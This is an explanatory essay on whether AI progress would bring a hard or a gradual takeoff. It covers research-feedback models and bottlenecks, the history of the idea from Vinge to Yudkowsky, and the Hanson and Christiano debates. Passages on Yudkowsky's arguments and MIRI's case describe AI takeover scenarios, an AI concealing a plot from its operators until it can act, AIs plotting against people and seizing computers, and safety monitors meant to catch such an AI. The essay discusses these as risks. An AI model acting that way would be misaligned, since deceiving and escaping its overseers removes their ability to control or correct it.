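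More efficient software doesn't automatically help either. It lets researchers run more experiments on the same hardware, but it also makes the largest training runs more powerful by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI might instead find methods that need less computing power, or make some discoveries without experiments, but they consider the question open.

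Research could also speed up a lot before a bottleneck stops it from accelerating further. In the earlier example, research could at most double at σ = 0.5, but at σ = 0.8 it could reach 16 times its original amount. Showing that thinking and computing power are complements therefore rules out endless acceleration in most cases, but it doesn't rule out a few very fast years.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could get better evidence by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

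### Training time

Adding researchers does not shorten some steps. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. At r = 2, the tenth doubling in the table lasts only eight days. If every doubling required a new three-month training run, none could take less than three months, and the ten doublings would take about 34 months instead of 20.

Laboratories might avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, or by finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less training. Nobody knows the limits of these methods.

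Ord examines this problem mathematically in a paper from August 2026. Taken literally, the r = 2 model reaches infinite A after about 20 and a half months. Ord shows that this result depends on the "generation time", the time needed to go around the feedback loop once. A 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows why. If computer speeds double after two years, and the faster computers then complete the next doubling in one year, the next in six months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If every generation must take at least, say, a month, only a finite number fit into any period. Growth can then be extremely fast but never infinite, however large the improvement in each generation.

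Ord thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software that lets it use tools, take only seconds, but they improve only a small part of what makes an AI good at research and would soon run out of gains. He describes a plausible path in which progress starts at the exponential rate set by human researchers, accelerates as AI shortens each generation, settles into a much faster exponential once the generations can't get any shorter, and then levels off.

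This is a weaker obstacle to a hard takeoff than it may seem, because getting from human level to superintelligence doesn't require infinite growth. Ord also notes that a minimum generation time doesn't prevent faster-than-exponential growth, since each generation could bring a larger improvement than the last. Even a one-time tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress at the human pace every year.

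### Work that is hard to automate or check

AI might do most research tasks very quickly but still have to wait for people to do the rest. If people have to do 10% of the work and everything else becomes instantaneous, research can go at most ten times faster. AI then multiplies the speed of progress by a fixed amount, and the loop accelerates further only if AI keeps taking over the remaining work.

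Research judgment is a likely example of such work. It includes deciding which ideas deserve an expensive experiment and whether a good result means what it appears to mean. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, and judgment is hard to check automatically.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, discusses this objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026). He responds to a comment by Cindy Wu, who argued that defining a good measure is most of the work, because researchers have to turn vague goals into something an AI can pursue without cheating. Patel replies that AI research already has good measures. One is how well a model predicts text it didn't see in training, which he regards as the basis of progress in pretraining. Others include how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, how many unsolved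 math problems it can solve, and whether it could discover general relativity from texts written before 1700.

He also argues that improvements in learning methods tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked for predicting text and generating images. He says the main improvements in training data have come from better filtering and better artificial data, which machine learning researchers can produce without being experts in other subjects.

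Patel's measures make it easier to tell whether an idea worked, but they help less in choosing which idea to try. A poor choice wastes computing power, which matters more when little is available for experiments, so the judgment problem and the compute bottleneck make each other worse. An AI with better judgment than any human would ease both.

Uneven progress can also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which AI self-improvement looks explosive for a while and then stalls. Suppose an AI system consists of two necessary processes that each use half of its computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, the whole system would be only twice as efficient. AI is likely to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing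 new kinds of model.

AI might also become superhuman at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. AI laboratories have relied heavily on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Models can get around this in mathematics and programming by generating attempts and checking them. Progress in biology might depend on slow physical experiments. An explosion confined to AI research and similar fields would fall short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

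### Fizzle, speed-up or explosion

In 2026, researchers published models meant to combine these forces and find the point at which the acceleration of progress becomes self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that continues without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

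A one-point rise in the index requires algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient. Algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled every year, so a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if a one-point rise makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it currently makes research about 9% more productive, based on the gains that AI engineers have reported.

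Below the threshold, AI still speeds up research, but the acceleration would fade without more people or computers. The 9% figure is a rough calculation and appears to be rising, so it shows at most that a self-sustaining explosion hadn't begun. Two of the economists stress this uncertainty in a note for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). They list several ways an acceleration could stall, including shortages of data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

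A slower loop also runs through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop can produce self-sustaining acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to produce it alone. Since the economic loop involves building things, it would probably look more like a gradual takeoff, at least at the start.

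In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli questions measuring AI research with a single quantity. In the simple model, enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

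An explosion requires AI efficiency and capability to both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do slow down everything else. If only capability improves, the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks, which leaves less AI labor for each one. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and both must be above 1.

To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Each time this length doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research work that previously only people could do. The resulting return is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), well above 1. The return for efficiency is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), barely above 1. Both estimates are uncertain.

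Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as a 49% probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, so it was the more likely obstacle. Estimates in his sources of how fast efficiency is improving vary widely. One implies a gain of about 9% a year, and another implies that efficiency more than triples each year. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

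The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which could make an explosion less likely than it suggests. It also leaves out the chance that AI develops much better research judgment than people have, which could make one more likely.

Even careful monitoring might not show in advance whether a hard takeoff will happen. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey from November 2026, points out that gains over a few generations don't necessarily lead to sustained acceleration. Ord goes further, arguing that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what comes next. Small differences near the threshold also have a large effect on the outcome, and several current estimates lie near it.

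### Jumps without a feedback loop

A hard takeoff could also begin if recalcitrance fell suddenly, for example because researchers found the one important idea they were missing. This is possible for almost any technology, but single ideas rarely cause such large jumps. Anyone making this argument needs a reason to think intelligence is unusual in this respect.

Another possibility is a hardware overhang, in which the world already has much more computing power than an advanced AI needs. If the obstacle is software, the first program that works could immediately run as a huge number of copies or at very high speed. One objection is that developers would already have used the spare hardware, because extra computing power helps weaker AI too and laboratories now spend enormous sums on it. Bostrom made a similar argument about knowledge, imagining an AI that reaches human level and then rapidly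 reads the internet. But current models train on much of the internet long before they reach that level.

Machines that are already in use can also create an overhang. Laboratories use a great deal of computing power to serve customers, and they could switch it to research once AI became good enough to make this worthwhile. Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on hardware that OpenAI already has. If AI reached the necessary level of ability quickly, the research workforce could grow a thousandfold without any new chips. The effect on the speed of progress would depend on the compute bottleneck, since the new researchers would still need computing power for their experiments.

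## Why is the view tied to Eliezer Yudkowsky?

People associate the hard takeoff view with Eliezer Yudkowsky because he gave it a specific mechanism, defended it in public for decades and co-founded a research institute to deal with the danger he thought a hard takeoff posed. He was not the first to imagine one, and he probably didn't invent the term. Its earliest documented use is by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, in 1998.

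### Vinge's singularity

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Like Good, he expected smarter minds to create still smarter ones, at ever shorter intervals. The change might come "in the blink of an eye" and surprise even the researchers who set it off. Besides AI, he thought greater-than-human intelligence could come from computer networks that "wake up", people merging with their computers, or biologists improving the human brain.

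Five years later, Robin Hanson organised a debate about the idea. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, that 13 did, and that Vinge replied to them. The people he invited included Yudkowsky, Good, Bostrom and the roboticist Hans Moravec. A two-week discussion followed on the Extropians email list, whose members were interested in radical future technology.

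On 16 September 1998, Hanson forwarded to the list a message from Vinge, *Singularity: Vinge responds* (Vinge, 1998). In it, Vinge sorted the possible futures into three groups: no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He didn't define the last two, so he may have expected readers to know them already, and an older use may exist. The word "takeoff" on its own was already in use on the list, since Yudkowsky had written four days earlier that enhancing human intelligence would have "a relatively long takeoff time".

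Vinge also ranked the outcomes by likelihood. He put "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution" first, meaning one that emerges from a network of many small devices. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people would never learn to manage very complex software. So the first person known to have considered a hard takeoff the most likely outcome didn't expect it to come from a single project. Yudkowsky's version made that expectation central to the idea.

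In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a soft takeoff as one that takes years, perhaps with no agreed beginning or end. He said a hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and would have no obvious precursors. He called it "a Very Bad Thing" and compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake.

Vinge still thought a hard takeoff plausible. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), he admitted that most of his friends who discussed the singularity found such speed unbelievable. He replied that Stone Age humans must have seemed impossibly fast to other animals, which could adapt only through natural selection. He also mentioned the Slammer worm, malicious software that in about 20 minutes reached nearly all the computers it could infect. The worm is weak evidence, because copying a finished program is much easier than inventing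 a better mind.

### Who expected a hard takeoff, and who hoped for a soft one

In 1998, Vinge thought a hard takeoff was the most likely outcome but hoped for a soft one. In 2005, he recommended work on intelligence amplification, the use of computers to extend people's abilities, partly because it might help researchers keep up with events.

Moravec both expected and preferred a gradual transition. Vinge recalled telling him about the singularity at a 1982 conference. Moravec agreed with everything except the name, because he thought the people taking part would find the change smooth and understandable, and he told Vinge, "I intend to ride that curve."

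Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the singularity, also belongs on the gradual side. Vinge's 2005 talk lists Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Moravec's *Robot* as examples of soft takeoff. Kurzweil's gradualism is easy to miss because his predictions are dramatic and people who expect everything to change in a week also use the word "singularity".

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was more sympathetic to a fast transition. In *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), he and Richard Loosemore called an intelligence explosion "a very likely outcome" and argued against a list of proposed bottlenecks. An explosion can begin slowly, so this isn't quite a prediction of a hard takeoff. LessWrong's wiki lists Goertzel, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and another AI researcher, Hugo de Garis, among those who have addressed whether a hard takeoff is feasible. The listing shows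 that de Garis took part in the discussion, but not which kind of takeoff he expected.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky set out his own version during the 1998 discussion. Max More, a philosopher and leading Extropian, had written that he was sure human-level AI would arrive but doubted that it would lead immediately to superintelligence. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. He based his answer on "seed AI", a program that can understand and rewrite its own code.

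Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to get stuck until it understood its own architecture, and then to improve in "a sharp snap upwards". With that understanding, it could rewrite itself to run more efficiently. This would free computing power and make it more intelligent, which would help it find further efficiencies. He thought this process would begin while the AI was below human level and rapidly carry it past that level.

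One of Yudkowsky's examples, a form of the hardware overhang, shows how large the jump could be. If the first crude seed AI needs 100 times the computing power of a human brain and then becomes as efficient as the brain, it needs only 1% of its hardware to match its old intelligence. It can use the other 99% to become smarter.

The same reasoning could also imply a delay. If human programmers were more efficient than evolution, they might create a seed AI on much less hardware, leaving the AI little spare computing power to exploit. Yudkowsky accepted that such an AI could stay at human level for years, though he thought ten was the upper limit. Even in 1998, his model allowed for a long pause at human level, where More expected one.

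He also explained why he expected the singularity to come from AI and not from enhanced humans. Human enhancement is a two-stage cycle in which technology improves people and those people then improve the technology, while an AI that rewrites itself needs only one stage. He thought the human cycle would also take years, because surgical enhancement would have to begin in infancy.

In *Singularity: Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) treated timing as the central issue. Yudkowsky had replied to a challenge by writing that only people with technical knowledge could assess his reasons. Hanson answered that he had enough technical knowledge to follow them, but had found very little about times or speeds on Yudkowsky's web pages. This was a fair complaint, because Yudkowsky had described how power, efficiency and intelligence might affect one another but had no measurements from which anyone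 could calculate a speed.

In September 2000, Yudkowsky also predicted that a seed AI project would cost less than a typical large corporation had spent preparing its computers for the year 2000 (*Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Yudkowsky 2000). He added that "expect" was too strong a word and that he could be badly wrong. The cost matters because a small, cheap project could more easily pull ahead unnoticed. Leading AI laboratories now spend far more than he predicted, which makes them much easier to notice, although they can still hide what their models can do.

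By 2002, people on the list already associated Yudkowsky with the extreme version of the view. One member thought that "Eliezer et al" favoured the "hardest takeoff" he knew of, in which an AI writes all the remaining software itself in the last few minutes before the singularity. The member added that the AI would then move everyone into a simulation without their noticing. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: singularity logic loop*, objected to the simulation but did not dispute the speed.

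He was by then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute's main concern was how to make an AI "Friendly", meaning benevolent towards people. A hard takeoff would make this urgent, because nobody could correct the AI's goals after it had surpassed its makers. Outsiders saw the connection too. GiveWell (2011), a charity evaluator, published notes of a conversation between its co-founder Holden Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute. Karnofsky asked how likely a hard takeoff was, and assumed that the institute's work would be relevant only if one happened.

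### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2008. MIRI later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The debate helped make "foom" the nickname for Yudkowsky's view, although Hanson wrote both of the 2008 posts with the word in their titles.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools useful for improving one another and keeps the improvements to itself. It plans to continue in secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

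He argued that tools have always helped people make better tools, but that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. At most three in history had been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. Anyone who expected a small AI project to cause another would need to explain why that project was so unusual.

Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate hypertext, video conferencing and email. Hanson thought this team was the best candidate to become an UberTool. But its inventions didn't make it radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small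 insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak. Better tools made the engineers somewhat more productive but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI that rewrote itself would improve the mind doing the improving. He used "recursivity" to mean how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its structure. He also thought farming was too modest a comparison, and preferred the appearance of animal brains and then human brains.

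Hanson next listed conditions that affect how far an industry's best competitor gets ahead. A lead tends to be larger if early winners gain an advantage in later rounds, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to be smaller if companies buy from one another, use common standards or can copy each other's methods. He thought differences in success had been much smaller in farming and industry than when life began, mainly because information leaked more easily.

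Yudkowsky agreed with every item on the list after Hanson reworded one sentence, but he disagreed about which ones would matter most for AI. He mainly emphasized recursivity and cumulative advantage. He also doubted that AI projects would share as freely as scientists do. If they had different values and each thought the first to succeed would win everything, they would have good reason to keep secrets. An AI that had taken over poorly defended computers could also defend them against later AIs. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

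Engelbart's failure is only one case, and lack of money may partly explain it. Hanson's stronger evidence is that he couldn't think of any small team that had suddenly gained great power through tools that improved one another. Yudkowsky's comparison with brains has a different weakness, because companies can learn from each other by hiring staff and reading papers, while chimpanzees couldn't copy the design of the human brain.

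### Language models in hindsight

Neither man's opening posts set out a formal test, but their arguments imply what each should have counted in his favour.

| Question | Favours Hanson | Favours Yudkowsky | Language models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do gains come from? | Many small innovations | A few deep insights | One very general design, then many refinements and much more computing power |
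| Do rivals keep up? | Ideas leak and the leaders stay close | One project pulls far ahead | Several companies have built comparable models |
| How strong is the feedback? | Better tools help the whole industry | An AI redesigns itself and rapidly outgrows its makers | AI speeds up AI research, but nobody has shown a runaway loop |
| What arrives first? | Uploaded human brains | AI that people design | AI that people train |

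The second row supports Hanson most strongly, while the last clearly counts against him. Astral Codex Ten calls his position less relevant than it was in 2008 because machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading. But his arguments about small innovations and leaked ideas don't depend on uploads, and they describe the AI industry fairly well.

Yudkowsky's early picture of the technology also looks dated. In *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) wanted the first milestones to be components that worked separately and then together to produce one "choreographed" thought, with all the machinery planned in advance. Developers now train a network on huge amounts of data and often don't know how it produces its answers. Such an AI can't rewrite its own mind as easily as a seed AI could edit readable code, though it can help train a successor.

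Astral Codex Ten also quotes Yudkowsky's view that GPT-3, an early large language model, had a "weirdly shallow kind of generality". He thought it could handle a very wide range of text but wasn't as smart or as deeply general as a chimpanzee. So he didn't think gradual progress in such systems showed that deeper intelligence would also arrive gradually.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, extends this argument to newer models. It accepts that the length of tasks AI can complete has followed a fairly smooth curve, but compares AI to nuclear fission, where a small, continuous change can have a sudden effect. If each neutron produces slightly less than one more, the reaction dies out, but if each produces slightly more than one, the reaction grows.

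The comparison is sound but makes the theory hard to test. If progress would be slow before the threshold anyway, years of slow progress are only weak evidence against a hard takeoff. They aren't evidence for one either, so Yudkowsky would need separate evidence that a threshold exists and is close.

### The 2013 report and Bostrom's book

Yudkowsky made a more careful case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 report that also appears in the debate book. He asked how much more intelligent an AI would become by using the intelligence it had to improve itself, and treated this as an open research question. Among other evidence, he considered how much cognitive ability larger brains added during human evolution.

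The report was partly a reply to people who extrapolate from past growth. Astral Codex Ten retells one of its examples, an argument with Kurzweil about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Yudkowsky asked whether researchers who thought a million times faster than people would still need a year and a half to develop the next generation of chips. Such researchers could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. In about 21 hours they could do more than two thousand years' worth, the span from Socrates' birth to Alan Turing's death.

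If thinking were the only input, they would need about 47 seconds. In practice they would need much longer, because factories and experiments wouldn't speed up as much. The example shows that a trend produced by human researchers may not continue once something much faster replaces them, but not how fast the new trend would be. That depends on returns and bottlenecks that economists are still trying to measure.

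Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a much larger audience in 2014. It was a bestseller by an Oxford philosopher, so many readers learned about the fast takeoff from it and not from a blog. Bostrom's argument also depended less on self-rewriting code. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he expected human-level AI to attract more interest and investment, and so more effort to improve it, even before the AI did most of that work. He thought this growth in effort alone could produce a fast or moderate takeoff.

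Bostrom was more cautious than Yudkowsky, since he didn't rule out a slow takeoff. His argument for a relatively fast takeoff was still one of the most controversial in the book, according to the reading-group summary. The claim that AI could take over in days is his most dramatic scenario, and readers who remember only that miss most of his uncertainty.

### A leap without self-improvement

In 2008, Yudkowsky's own explanation of a hard takeoff relied mainly on self-improvement. He later came to think that human engineers might produce the dangerous leap first, by enlarging existing systems or discovering a better method.

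In his 2021 exchange with Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky used human evolution as an example of a sudden jump in ability. Human brains have roughly four times as many neurons as chimpanzee brains, which have roughly four times as many as rhesus monkey brains, but only the step to humans led to mathematics and spaceships. Astral Codex Ten compares this to language models, where most hundredfold increases in size might bring ordinary improvements until one brings a dramatic one. Yudkowsky considered even this too gradual, and expected the decisive system to come from a new discovery, as the first aeroplane did.

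This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal. In 2021 he still argued that an AI smarter than people would be better at developing AI. But his view no longer requires self-improvement to start the takeoff, so evidence that self-improvement has weak returns weakens his view less than it would have in 2008. His view now depends instead on the assumption that ability rises sharply at some point even when people are doing the research.

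### Does his case for extinction need a hard takeoff?

MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement, sets out the institute's current case in full. Rob Bensinger was the main author, and Yudkowsky and Soares reviewed it. MIRI argues that AI won't stop at human level, and that superintelligence will pursue goals, probably the wrong ones, and be able to destroy humanity. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively.

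Only the first step is directly about takeoff. MIRI expects AI with human-level generality to lead "quickly" to superintelligence, partly through feedback loops. It also argues that computers tend to overtake people rapidly "even in the absence of feedback loops". One of its examples is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from scratch and became far better than any human in three days.

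In the discussion below the statement, critics objected that this pattern is less common than MIRI suggests. Chess programs were comparable to human players in the mid-1960s but took about 40 years to become seriously superhuman. Go programs took about eight years to progress from playing reasonably well to beating everyone. One defender agreed that the passage was hyperbolic and suggested that people usually fall behind "within just a handful of years", which would be fast by historical standards but not a hard takeoff.

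The other steps don't mention speed, but one of them may rely on it. MIRI argues that people will have to solve many safety problems on the "first critical try", with little time to practise on weaker systems. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, replied that two years with roughly human-level AI would change the situation a great deal. Researchers could study these systems and use them for safety work, and the danger of AI would be much more obvious to everyone.

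Yudkowsky argued that the problem remains even if progress is gradual. He compared AI to a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn down a city. Its owners can gain experience while it is small, but they still have to apply those lessons correctly the first time it is strong enough to kill them. In his view, this is true whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, and even if there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

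Shlegeris accepted that some risk would remain but saw no reason to think the lessons would probably fail. He distinguished the point when AIs start plotting against people from the point when they could win. If plotting starts long before AIs could win, researchers can study it in weak systems and try out remedies. If it starts long after, people will have very capable AIs that aren't plotting and can help with safety. The dangerous case is when the two points are close together, which rapid progress makes more likely.

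Yudkowsky answered with a calculation based on invented numbers, which illustrates his pessimism but isn't evidence for it. He supposed that 24 things change between the safe period and the dangerous one. Researchers notice early signs of 12 and think of another six in advance, which leaves six surprises. If those six defeat even a third of the safety measures, he argued, everyone dies. Another commenter pointed out that this follows only if every measure is essential. With several independent monitors, a single working monitor might be enough to catch the AI.

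MIRI's basic warning does not depend on a hard takeoff, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals could be just as dangerous if it took ten years to develop. The estimate of more than 90% is harder to defend without a hard takeoff. One critic in the discussion put the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%, and another participant thought a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely. Someone who had edited the statement was only 70% confident that most of its points also applied to a slow takeoff.

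Yudkowsky can accept gradual progress and keep his confidence only if he believes that people would waste the extra time or that it wouldn't be enough, and he believes both. If progress is slow, his case depends more on how badly people would respond than on how AI develops. He told Shlegeris that a society which searched carefully for every problem and waited for tested solutions was "obviously not the society we are currently finding ourselves inside".

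## What did Paul Christiano defend instead, and has he changed his mind?

After the 2008 debate, Paul Christiano replaced Hanson as the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. Christiano led OpenAI's work on alignment, which means making AI do what people intend, and now heads the Alignment Research Center. He shares Yudkowsky's fear that AI could take over, and he also expects an intelligence explosion. But Christiano thought weaker AI would transform the world before superintelligence arrived, while Yudkowsky thought the world might look fairly normal until then.

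In November 2026, Christiano said that superintelligence might be less than a year away. The statement is partly about timelines, even though it sounds much more like Yudkowsky than like a gradualist.

### The argument of "Takeoff speeds"

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build. That AI would still be extraordinarily useful, and would bring almost as much economic growth and military power. Growth would pass through 30% a year on its way from 3% to 3,000%, instead of jumping straight there.

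This only works if many people are trying. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano reasoned that six months earlier, raising half as much to train an AI that could merely transform the world would almost certainly have been worthwhile, because its owner would have made huge profits for six months. One company might miss that opportunity, but an industry full of rich companies looking for one probably wouldn't.

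Christiano answered the usual arguments for a sudden jump in the same way. He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have sped up research. If general intelligence is what makes AI useful, developers will build it in as early as they can, even if the first version is slow or expensive. Removing the last people from AI research won't suddenly speed it up, because by then they will be adding very little. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this last point with numbers. Before a breakthrough takes no human work at all, there will be a time when it takes 0.001 hours, and going from there to zero changes almost nothing.

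None of this rules out a jump from a single missing idea, though Christiano thought one unlikely. In 2021 he gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling in one year without first having doubled over a four-year period. He expected even his "slow" takeoff to take only a few years, and warned that people "could easily drop the ball" if they didn't prepare.

### Yudkowsky's counterexamples

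In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section and then argued with Christiano directly. His main objection was that a small improvement in a design can have an enormous effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95% of a plot from its operators has reason to hold off acting until it can hide all of it, which might take only hours of further development.

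Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that suddenly made computers much better at Go. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the jump, which Christiano put at a few years of normal progress. He attributed it to how little money had gone into Go programs before, which made it easy for a large laboratory to overtake the individuals who had been writing them. He didn't expect anyone to do the same to an industry that had invested trillions of dollars.

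Yudkowsky replied that companies had been investing billions in better software at the time, just not in Go. He argued that breakthroughs often happen just outside the best-funded areas. He said the AI that ends the world might be a strange prototype of this kind, and that the trillions spent on more conventional AI wouldn't prevent it. So far, the leading systems have come from the most crowded part of the field, where several companies build similar language models. That fits Christiano's account better, though a strange prototype could still appear.

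Yudkowsky's comparison of chimpanzees and humans was harder for Christiano to explain. He answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so it could have left large and easy improvements unused, whereas AI companies are trying to make their products useful and would make such improvements quickly. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that makes brilliant products for years without a sales department. Sales rise sharply when it finally opens one, but only because it had neglected something obvious.

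Yudkowsky pointed out that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. Abilities that developed for chipping stone axes and outwitting other people were general enough for building reactors. A fairly small change to a brain can therefore produce a huge range of new abilities, and AI developers might come across a similar change. Christiano's reply explains why the jump could have happened in evolution without happening in AI, but it doesn't show that AI won't have one.

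They also disagreed about whether there would be any warning signs in the economy. Yudkowsky thought regulation would keep most useful AI off the market, so output might grow at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build the factories, robots and power lines that AI made possible.

The exchange moved some readers towards Yudkowsky. Astral Codex Ten reports a small survey in which the median answer went from 5 to 7, on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky). Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus still gave Christiano's version of a slow takeoff a 69% chance, about four percentage points less than before.

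### A bet on mathematics

Christiano and Yudkowsky both wanted to find a prediction that would show who was right, but their views implied similar things about the near future. Christiano expected AI to become steadily more valuable, and Yudkowsky could accept years of that before a sudden end. When they discussed Codex, an early coding assistant from OpenAI, Yudkowsky said it wouldn't surprise him if the technology stagnated for five years or made a massive leap in two. Christiano complained that someone who predicts so little shouldn't claim later that events have proved him right.

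Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano recorded their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16% chance of being able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and a 4% chance of being able to solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025.

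Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold, as *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) describes. Both were general language models working without outside tools, and both solved the first five problems and missed the sixth. Traders on prediction markets had thought a gold medal unlikely that year.

The bet was weak evidence about takeoff. Yudkowsky had given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, so a reader who started out trusting them equally should now trust Yudkowsky at most twice as much. Christiano thought even that might be too much, because neither of them had studied the question carefully. He also listed reasons they could learn little about their main dispute from the result: few people had invested in AI that proves theorems, there was almost no past trend to extrapolate,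 and the work had little economic value. His argument for gradual progress was about fields with many investors, a past trend to extrapolate, and high economic value.

The way AI reached gold doesn't look much like foom either. Google had scored 28 points the year before, although with more time, and then two rival companies got the same gold-medal score at the same contest. Christiano had been wrong about how soon this would happen, as had many people closer to the work. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, had predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier set of problems, by July 2025, and he had thought other forecasters were too optimistic.

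Christiano wrote beforehand, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, that losing the bet, with an AI winning gold, might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He added that he would change his mind less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is roughly what happened. By his own rule, the result should have left his probability of a hard takeoff between 30% and 50%.

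### What he said in November 2026

Christiano gave three days of talks in November 2026, after METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up AI research. He also gave a long interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), speaking as a private citizen although he had recently joined OpenAI's board. He said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development did not slow down, and he put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. He thought the risk would be significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without serious precautions.

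Christiano's main short-term worry was that AI companies are automating their own research. He thought that if this led to an intelligence explosion, people would quite likely lose control of their AI systems during it.

Christiano doubts that companies will be able to keep developing AI and slow down once the models become dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence and held it back for safety, he thinks there is a good chance that someone would steal the model or the methods for making it. The company would then have to choose between continuing with a system it couldn't control and letting a less careful rival overtake it.

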